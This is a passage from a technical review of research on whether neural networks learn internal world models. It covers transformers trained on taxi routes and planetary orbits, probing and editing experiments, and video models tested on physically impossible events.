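When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they also changed its encoded position to a neighbouring intersection from which a different turn was needed. The network chose that turn in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the edit used a random intersection. To test the streets, they inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the network a turn. For 77% of 8,934 streets, the representation of the correct next intersection strengthened more than that of any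 other intersection. The Othello edits had not tested transitions in this way.

There is also some evidence of simulation. On rides of about 30 turns, erasing the network's record of earlier positions cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing its record of earlier turns left the accuracy at 99.0%. The network therefore works out the current position largely from previous ones. The experiments on Pong and hidden Markov processes could not establish this. But, as in Othello-GPT, each update that builds on the last needs another layer. The researchers read the position at layer 18, so on rides this long some updates must cover several turns at once.

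Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to errors in how the network represents the taxi's location. Its representations of 4,516 intersections overlap, and when the signal for the taxi's actual intersection is weak, the signal for another can dominate and favour turns that are illegal at the actual one. This happens mostly on rides unlike those in training. In the routes used to reconstruct the map, the destination was typically 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. Vafa and colleagues had found similar false streets with more typical destinations, but they used 50,000 routes, enough for even rare errors to add many streets.

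The compression failures have a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes. Moving the destination from at most 4 turns away to more than 60, while keeping the routes the same, cut the score from 0.98 to 0.17. For this network, compression therefore largely measures how difficult the rest of the ride is. However, strengthening the correct position in the activations throughout the ride raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours from 63% to 72%. Either this intervention is crude or the network has problems besides losing track of its position.

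Behavioural tests that compare a network's predictions after different histories can thus show, without examining its internals, that its outputs do not follow one coherent map. Counting legal turns would have missed the problem. But the tests cannot show whether the map is wrong or the network fails to use it reliably. Researchers can also compare the network's internal activity after different histories. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures the overlap in active neurons between histories that lead to the same state. It reports that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the states well by this measure, though shared activity alone does not show that a network uses those states.

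The networks trained on shortest paths do seem to lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, and editing the position rarely worked. Quanta Magazine presented the Manhattan result as evidence that a network can give nearly perfect directions by combining many heuristics, without a coherent map. That may well be true of these networks, but it does not fit the one trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues' probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-paths network 91% of the time, while Beckmann and colleagues' method could do so only 19% of the time. The reason for this gap is unclear, but the trained probe may have combined clues that a comparison with averages misses.

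## Planetary orbits: does accurate prediction bring Newton's law with it?

The tests on taxi routes examined whether a network's predictions fit a single map, but only on the task it had already learned. Another approach is to give the network a new task that depends on the same hidden state. If it already has a model of that state, it should learn the new task from only a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with planetary orbits.

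The idea comes from the history of astronomy. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predict planets' positions very accurately, but they don't explain why planets move this way and don't help with other problems. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from this law and apply it to many other problems. Since both accounts predict the same orbits, accurate predictions can't show which one a network has learned.

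### A very accurate predictor

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) then learned to predict the next position in each sequence.

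On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets don't move far between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating the last position would score about 0.998 when compared with guessing the average position on each orbit. The transformer is still an excellent predictor of orbits by any ordinary standard. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

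### The inductive bias probe

A few examples fit many rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a model of some hidden state should favour rules that depend on that state. For their test, the inductive bias probe, they create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the proposed state. They fine-tune (train a little further) a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, then compare its predictions for different inputs.

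Let φ(x) be the true state after input x, and let m(x) be the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on one dataset. When there are finitely many states and the output is 0 or 1, the probe has two measures, both averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same prediction for two inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions when the states differ.

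Suppose a counter starts on the left of two squares. The sequences "stay" and "right, left" end on the left square, while "right, stay" and "right" end on the right square. Each dataset randomly labels each square 0 or 1, and each sequence takes the label of the square where it ends. Two learners are given the labels for "stay" and "right, stay" and predict the other two. One learner tracks the counter's position, while the other assigns the same label to sequences of the same length. The table lists their answers in the order "stay"; "right, left"; "right, stay"; "right".

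| Labels of left and right square | Learner that tracks the counter | Learner that goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The learner that tracks the counter always gives the first two sequences the same answer, and does the same for the last two, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5 because the two squares have the same label in half the datasets. The learner that uses length has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. A learner that always answers 0 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the probe needs both measures.

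Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, that means doubling R-IB and subtracting 1, and simply doubling D-IB. On the rescaled R-IB and D-IB respectively, the first learner scores 1 and 1, the second 0 and 0.5, and the third 1 and 0.

An advantage of the inductive bias probe is that it doesn't depend on how a network encodes the state. It requires only knowing whether two inputs lead to the same board. Linear probes on Othello-GPT, by contrast, failed when researchers labelled discs "black" and "white" and succeeded with "mine" and "yours".

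### Five samples, five formulas

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These are continuous quantities, so Vafa and colleagues measured how far apart two predictions were instead of checking whether they were equal. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets in which the output was a weighted sum of the state's components, and compared it with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

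They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force vectors at the other points poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they trained it to predict only the strength of the force. They described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which left out distance, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

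Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample seems too strong, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple formula fits well. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulation, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is about 0.54 for every planet, so the search had probably found nothing much better than a constant. The five formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they are not good evidence that the predictions follow five other laws.

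The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses. In these simulations a planet has at most 0.2% of its star's mass. Making it ten times as heavy makes the force ten times as strong but leaves its orbit almost unchanged, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including the force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. If the force is 8 at distance 1, Newton's law gives 2 at distance 2 whatever the masses are. But the network would have to store both values for each of 1,000 orbits. In another version, the two bodies had similar masses, so the masses did affect the visible motion. The formula was then F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This is still wrong, but the force at least weakens with distance.

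They also tested three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not find Newton's law in them. The models' training data certainly covered the law, so the failure shows only that they didn't apply it to unlabelled numbers. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

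### Line walks and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on walks along a line of up to five squares, and on Othello. They compared transformers with networks that update an internal state one step at a time, such as the older, recurrent LSTM and the newer Mamba-2. After pretraining on legal sequences, all the networks almost always predicted legal moves. The "untrained" networks in the table started fine-tuning from random weights.

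| | Line walk, R-IB | Line walk, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

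On the line walk, the transformer did worse than all the networks that update a state step by step. On Othello, pretraining on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so by these measures a network with random weights had a better inductive bias towards the board. Yet pretraining helped the transformer a great deal on new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without pretraining. Pretraining improved the accuracy of all five kinds of network on all three such tasks.

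The published transfer results cast doubt on what the Othello scores measure. Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better scores transfer better to new tasks, citing correlations between transfer and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but they report these correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations between the ratio and accuracy on the three tasks are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These match the reported sizes but are all negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to transfer worse. An untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations stay negative without it. R-IB alone does better, with a correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy on the disc-counting task.

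Vafa and colleagues suggest that a network that doesn't group sequences by their state may instead group them by their legal next moves, since that is all it needs to predict the next move in random games. To test this, they split D-IB according to whether two different states allow the same moves. The pretrained Othello transformer distinguished boards less well when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63). All five kinds of network showed the same pattern on both tasks.

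At least for the line walk, the gap has another possible explanation, because a network that merely confused nearby squares would produce it too. On a line of five squares, the three in the middle allow the same moves, but they are also on average only 1.3 squares apart, compared with 2.3 for pairs that allow different moves. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. A network fine-tuned to predict the whole Othello board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. To rule out luck, one would need to know how often the same number of random errors leaves the legal moves unchanged.

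These results may still be compatible with the experiments in which researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board and the predicted moves changed accordingly. The network could calculate the board in its middle layers and use it to find the legal moves, leaving mostly the legal moves in the last layer. Brief fine-tuning will tend to rely on whatever is easiest to read in that layer, so a few examples of a new task might not be enough to make the network use the board for that task too.

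### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer failed and found three features of its design that matter.

The first is how it receives coordinates. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so before training, the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its list with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. In experiments with simple sine waves, the error 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. Liu and colleagues suggest using fewer bins or giving the network the coordinates as ordinary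 numbers.

They argue that a network without a good map of space can't calculate distances, let alone gravity. But they measured only the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. Later layers must recover positions much more accurately, or the network could not predict orbits so well.

The second feature is random noise, added to the past positions during training. When coordinates are ordinary numbers, small errors build up as a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues used the noise to fix this by teaching the network to correct for errors. At every dataset size, these networks predicted better than networks with binned coordinates, given the right amount of noise.

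The third feature is how many past positions the network receives. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration at each moment, so two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one. Fitting an ellipse works better with many positions. Liu and colleagues trained networks that received either the last 2 positions or the last 100, and used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's parameters, such as length, width and orientation.

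| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The crossed pattern is the most convincing part of this evidence. The same method favours force in one network and ellipses in the other, whereas a probe that was too powerful would score well for both quantities in both networks. The available information alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since in these simulations two positions a known time apart are generally enough to determine the whole ellipse.

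But decoding the force at 0.999 doesn't show that the network found Newton's law, for two reasons. One is that the force is almost contained in the correct answer. For a short time step Δt, a planet of mass 1 moves according to

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + F(t)Δt²

Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2, in units where a planet at distance 1 feels a force of 1 towards the star. On a circular orbit of that size, three successive horizontal coordinates are 0.980, 1 and 0.980. The formula gives a force of (0.980 − 2 + 0.980)/0.04, or about −1, which is correct. A weighted sum of the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third therefore gives the force, however the prediction was made. In Li and colleagues' terms, the force is barely "emergent". The approximation gets worse when a planet passes close to its star, so this calculation does not fully explain a score of 0.999.

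The other reason is that every star in these simulations has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. Even a layer with random weights computes many non-linear functions of the position, and a weighted sum of these might approximate the force well. Running the same probe on an untrained network would test this, but Liu and colleagues report no such control for the force. They also did not edit the activations to see whether either network uses what the probes found.

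An edit could test this with a precise prediction. In the example above, doubling the represented force should move the next position inwards by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04. The researcher would have to edit an early layer, because in the last layer the direction for force may just be part of the output. For the network that sees 100 positions, the corresponding edit would rotate the represented ellipse without changing the planet's current position.

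It seems possible to get this kind of evidence for simpler systems. IAIFI, a US AI and physics research institute, describes a study of transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The study used two correlational and two causal criteria, and concluded that the networks calculate the motion by a standard method that physicists use.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

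If a network fails to learn a new task from a few examples, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or fine-tuning may fail to make use of knowledge it has. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for a third possibility, that fine-tuning erases the knowledge. They trained a transformer like the original one on orbits and tried several ways of recovering the force on the planet. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true force on 50 test sets unlike the training data.

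| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the activations in the deeper layers had changed a great deal, and individual units there were less closely related to the planet's speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow data, since every star in their fine-tuning set had the mass of the sun. That explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' test on our own solar system but not their larger experiment, where the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses and the formulas were still nonsensical.

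The result seriously undermines the inductive bias probe as a test of what a network *contains*, because fine-tuning changes all the weights, and a failure afterwards is therefore little evidence of what was there before. The probe is less affected as a test of what the network can readily *use*. Vafa and colleagues defined it in terms of how a network learns, and if ordinary fine-tuning destroys a network's knowledge of forces, the network is bad at applying that knowledge to new tasks.

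Internò and colleagues, however, overstate their result in saying that their probe recovers Newton's law. Their best formula for its predictions is a 1/r² term plus another term that they regard as noise. In Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r², but in this formula the star's mass appears only in the supposed noise and the planet's mass doesn't appear at all. In another candidate formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. Their control on the raw coordinates is useful but easy to beat, because a weighted sum of coordinates can't calculate a distance, whereas almost any non-linear layer could help. As with Liu and colleagues' networks, a comparison with random weights would be more informative. On the real solar system, the probe did well for most planets, but its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

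The probe also doesn't show that the original network uses the force to predict orbits. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) shows how misleading decoding can be here. Liao and Cao trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, then decoded quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as energy. To test whether a network used such a quantity, they replaced its value in the activations with the value from another state and checked whether the output changed to match. In a system with Newtonian gravity, energy was decodable with an R² of 0.80, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.02. For angular momentum in a similar system, the R² was 0.99 and the correlation was 0.02.

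When Liao and Cao trained a new output to report the quantity, the same edits did change that output, and they conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a quantity. The change in the new output is less surprising than the lack of effect on next-state predictions, because an output trained to report energy must get it from somewhere in the activations. Their main test edited a single direction, and a network may store the same quantity in several, but they report that editing up to 16 directions at once also had no effect on next-state predictions. A network that has a planet's position and velocity doesn't need its energy to predict the next position. But a network that uses Newton's method must calculate force, so making the same edit to force would be a fairer test. None of these studies reports making that edit on an orbit transformer.

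### Changing how the network learns

Training choices also affect how well an orbit transformer later learns to predict forces. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar transformers, fine-tuned each on 25 known forces per orbit, and measured how closely the predicted forces matched the true directions. A score of 1 means the directions matched exactly, and 0 means they were no closer than a right angle on average. An ordinary transformer scored 0.34. One that received each planet's position relative to its star, and was also trained to predict how its own activations would change over time, scored 0.54. It also scored higher on more elongated orbits (0.51 against 0.31) and on orbits around a star with twice the mass (0.41 against 0.27). These figures come from a single training run of each network.

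The score depends more on how well the network uses positions than on whether it has learned the law of gravity. The force on a planet always points at its star, so a network can get the direction right without representing masses or the inverse square of the distance. The ordinary transformer's low score therefore suggests that after fine-tuning the network makes poor use even of the positions, which is a more basic failure than not having learned the law of gravity. The low score does not favour Kepler over Newton, because a network that fitted ellipses would also need to represent the star's position. Poor use of the positions probably also explains part of the error in the force vectors in Vafa and colleagues' experiment.

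Christou and colleagues also found that forecasts can be more accurate without following physical laws more closely. A network that compares pairs of bodies had less than a third of the position error of an otherwise identical network (0.063 against 0.203), but the angular momentum of its orbits drifted more (0.61 against 0.45).

### Is Kepler's model good enough?

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* treats the Newtonian model as the true one and the Keplerian model as what a network learns without the right constraints. Liu's commentary on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), is more tolerant of the Keplerian model. He points out that people can predict a ball's path without solving Newton's equations, and says that a transformer that continues ellipses also has a world model, but a different one.

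In these experiments, a network that settled on Kepler's ellipses would seem to have found the process that generated its data, at the level of detail the data could reveal. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Nothing in 10 million such sequences would count against Kepler's account. But such a network would be unable to go beyond that process, as the tests with forces require.

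Liu therefore suggests training on more varied motion. Ellipses don't describe chaotic systems, such as three stars of similar mass, but Newton's law describes both these systems and planets. If a network trained on both kinds of motion still failed to learn about forces from a few examples, that would be much stronger evidence that it hadn't learned Newton's law. Vafa's claim is also limited to the networks tested. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he says that his team was asking whether AI has so far progressed from predictions to world models, not whether it ever could.

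## Video models: surprise at impossible events and physics read from activations

The orbit transformers received coordinates, so they never had to find the planets. A network that learns from ordinary video has to work out what the objects are as well as how they move, and researchers usually have no formula to check its predictions against. Developmental psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method to deal with a similar problem in infants, who can't describe what they expect. Infants watch two scenes that are the same except for one impossible event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one scene, but never reappears in the other. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing. Infants may also look longer because they prefer one of the pictures, so experimenters usually let them get used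 to similar scenes first.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this method to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

### Surprise as prediction error

V-JEPA consists of an encoder, which turns video into an internal representation, and a predictor. During training, the researchers hide large blocks of each video, and the predictor has to fill in the representation of those blocks. The correct representation comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the whole video. Because the predictor doesn't have to fill in pixels, the network can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact pattern of ripples on water.

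After training, the researchers show V-JEPA the start of a video and compare its prediction with what follows. The error is called surprise:

S = ‖p(f(past frames)) − g(future frames)‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor and g is the copy of the encoder. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. If the predicted representation is (0.5, 0.2) and the actual one is (0.1, 0.3), the surprise is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

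Surprise depends on the scene as well as on the event. In one test of whether objects persist, V-JEPA's surprise averaged 0.570 for impossible videos and 0.560 for possible ones. This difference of 0.010 is smaller than the standard deviation between videos, which was 0.012 to 0.016, so it is hard to detect in a single video. Comparing a matched pair of possible and impossible videos cancels out most of this variation because the rest of the scene is the same.

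Prediction errors can also differ for reasons unrelated to physics. A program that predicts each frame will repeat the last would have a large error when a ball vanishes in full view, because many pixels change. The IntPhys test uses sets of four videos to guard against this. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the test's successor, in which a ball rolls down a path and either changes course or goes straight on. Going straight on is impossible if a brick is in the way, and changing course is impossible if there is no brick. A program that reacts to every change of course, whether or not there is a brick, gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%.

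Other tests control less well for how hard the videos are to predict. In the InfLevel test of gravity, someone drops an object into a container, and an earlier clip shows whether the container has a bottom. V-JEPA can't use information from that far back, so Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every container had a bottom. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of networks with random weights. In the relabelled videos, nothing more happens after a possible drop, but after an impossible one the object bounces on the table. The bounce is harder to predict even for a network that has learned nothing about containers.

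### What V-JEPA detects

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on two sets of computer-simulated videos, IntPhys and GRASP, and one set of real footage, InfLevel. Without any training on these tests, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The table compares five smaller V-JEPA networks with 20 untrained ones, and lists only the properties on which training made a statistically significant difference.

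| Test and property | V-JEPA (% correct) | Untrained (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: objects persist | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys: objects move without jumps | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys: objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP: objects persist | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP: objects move without jumps | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP: unsupported objects fall off platforms | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP: objects in mid-air fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
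| GRASP: objects keep moving in the same way | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel: objects persist | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of colour, solidity and collisions, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. The InfLevel failures are weak evidence about physics because those videos also require remembering an earlier clip, but the GRASP failures are stronger evidence. V-JEPA seems to have learned that objects persist and usually fall, but not what happens when they come into contact. Expecting objects to persist also falls well short of modelling forces and masses.

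A larger V-JEPA matched or beat people on IntPhys's private test set. On pairs of videos that tested whether objects persist, it was wrong 0.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for people. Judging videos one at a time was harder for both. When an object jumped from place to place behind a screen, V-JEPA was wrong 44% of the time and people 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These results don't show that V-JEPA follows a hidden ball from moment to moment. Its predictor fills in a span of future frames at once, much as PhysNet predicted the later positions of falling blocks directly from the first image. V-JEPA could produce the same surprise by mapping the ball's speed before it went behind the screen directly to the time it should reappear.

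Garrido and colleagues argue that the key is predicting in a learned internal space. VideoMAEv2, which has a similar design but predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the researchers had to ask them in words which video was impossible. Gemini refused to choose 10% to 15% of the time, which counted as an error. Both models are now far out of date.

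Later results weaken the argument about pixels. Bordes and colleagues report that Cosmos-4B scored 85% on IntPhys. Cosmos predicts video in a compressed form produced by a separate network, so learning the representation and the prediction together does not seem necessary for a high score. VideoMAEv2's low score may also reflect the measure more than what the network has learned. An error summed over pixels includes every unpredictable detail of texture, which can outweigh the effect of one impossible event. As described below, probes find a good deal of information about plausibility in the VideoMAE family.

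Some psychologists think that infants are born with systems for representing objects. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a general learning method can acquire expectations about how objects behave without this built-in knowledge, because a V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. This does not show that infants learn the same way, partly because the network was trained on those 128 hours so many times that it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

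### A harder test

IntPhys 2 keeps the sets of four videos but uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. People scored 96.4%. The best V-JEPA 2 result was 57.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, and the original V-JEPA scored 53.8%.

The true gap may be even larger. V-JEPA 2's score corresponds to 291 of the 506 pairs in the main set, so the researchers probably scored it by comparing videos in pairs, while people rated one video at a time. Bordes and colleagues also report each network's best result over many settings. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% when tested once, with the best settings, on a separate set of videos.

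V-JEPA 2 may fail because it has learned little about objects or because it cannot retain what it has seen for long enough. The videos last about ten seconds, while networks of this kind process only a few seconds at a time. Surprise alone can't distinguish these explanations, but one could test them by showing the same realistic scenes with the object hidden for half a second, one second and two seconds. A network that lacks only memory should do well when the object is hidden briefly and get steadily worse as it is hidden for longer.

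### Generated videos

Networks that generate video make their predictions visible. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a video remains.

Kang and colleagues (2024) trained such models on simulated balls moving in two dimensions. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that larger models still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics beyond the training range and instead imitated the nearest training example. Suppose the balls in the training videos move at 1 to 4 metres per second. Within that range, a network that copies and blends examples gives nearly the same answers as one that has learned a law. Given a ball at 6 metres per second, the copying network would slow it towards 4, while the network that had learned the law would keep it at 6. The failure to extrapolate is therefore good evidence that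 those models did not apply a general law of motion. But a network can represent the positions of objects correctly while having only a patchwork of rules for moving them, as with the Othello network's local rules.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 real experiments covering solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the start of an experiment and a written description, then produces the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. Because repeats of the same experiment never look identical, a perfect score requires only as close a match as the two real takes have with each other. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*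 (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that realism is only weakly correlated with physical correctness.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear descriptions for 69 of the original benchmark's 198 test videos, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description said that a platform rotated, when it was a paintbrush that rotated on the platform. The original score also divided by the average match between two takes of the same experiment, calculated over the whole dataset. If the two takes overlap by 0.9 in one experiment and 0.3 in another, the average is 0.6, so a generator that does as well as a second take gets 1.5 for the first and only 0.5 for the second. Rädsch and colleagues score each experiment against its own second take. With all their corrections, the ranking of six generators, including Sora 2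 and Wan 2.2, changed about as much as if four of the 15 pairs of generators had swapped order, so small differences on the original benchmark are not very meaningful.

More recent tests still find serious errors. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally did worse when several physical laws applied in turn than when only one did. Such sequences require carrying the position and speed at the end of one stage into the next, as a simulation does. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that generators capture regularities associated with physical behaviour but do not enforce laws as hard constraints. That is true, but hard constraints are too strict a test for an internal model, since the noisy simulator that matched people's judgments of block towers also often made wrong predictions.

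In *The Latent Clock*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) gave two generators, Wan2.2 and LTX-Video, the first frame of each of 224 videos in which a ball drops to the ground. Neither generator produced an accurate bounce. The criteria were demanding, since the bounce had to come within 0.1 seconds of the right time and have about the right speed, and one frame can't show exactly how bouncy a ball is. But in most cases (149 for Wan2.2 and 181 for LTX-Video) there was no detectable collision.

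Fu and colleagues trace part of the problem to compression. Generators usually work on a compressed video in which one list of numbers represents four to eight frames, and a bounce can fall in the middle of such a group. They measure how far the ball moves within a group, relative to its size:

ρ = vkΔ/ℓ

where v is the ball's speed towards the surface, k is the number of frames per group, Δ is the time between frames and ℓ is the ball's diameter. A ball 0.2 metres across that hits the ground at 3 metres per second, in a video with 30 frames per second, moves half its diameter in one frame (ρ = 0.5) and four diameters in eight frames (ρ = 4). The researchers trained their own generators with different values of k. The share of inaccurate collisions rose from 30% with one frame per group to 66% with eight.

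Compression can also spoil a correct video. When the researchers compressed and decompressed accurate simulations, without generating anything, up to 58% of collisions came out wrong, usually because the ball rebounded at the wrong speed. An impossible bounce in the output therefore does not prove that the generator has a false model of bouncing. But compression does not explain every failure, since 30% of collisions failed even with one frame per group.

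Their repair places more frames around each collision and trains the compression network to preserve the rebound speed. It cut failures from 28.1% to 4.8% in a generator trained on their simulations. But the method first estimates when the collision will happen, then passes the frame times to the generator. These times strongly hint at when the collision occurs, so the improvement does not come only from knowledge the generator already had.

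### Reading plausibility from a generator

If the output can go wrong for such reasons, a generator's activations might contain more accurate physics than its videos show. Esmati and colleagues tested this in three diffusion models. They first needed the activations a model would have if it were generating a particular test video. At each step, a diffusion model calculates the direction in which to change its current mixture of noise and video. The researchers started from a finished video and followed these directions backwards to noise, recording the activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

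The probes on the generator WAN-1.3B were right 81.3% of the time on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos that enter the generator did no better than chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that information about physical plausibility arises inside the generator as a by-product of learning to remove noise.

Averaging could produce most of the gap with V-JEPA 2, because both figures are averages over all of a network's layers. Joseph and colleagues found that probe accuracy on V-JEPA 2 stays near chance for the first third of its layers and then rises sharply. A network that scored 50% in a third of its layers and 82% in the rest would average about 71%. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, and Joseph and colleagues report 85% to 95% for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys after the rise.

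The result also depends on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes with attentive ones, which can combine information from different moments in the video. On IntPhys 2, a set of four videos counted as correct only if both possible videos received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six (17%). Minimal Video Pairs requires the right answer for both videos in a pair, which independent guessing would achieve 25% of the time. They trained all the probes on part of each test and scored them on the rest.

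| Network | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | Minimal pairs, linear (%) | Minimal pairs, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

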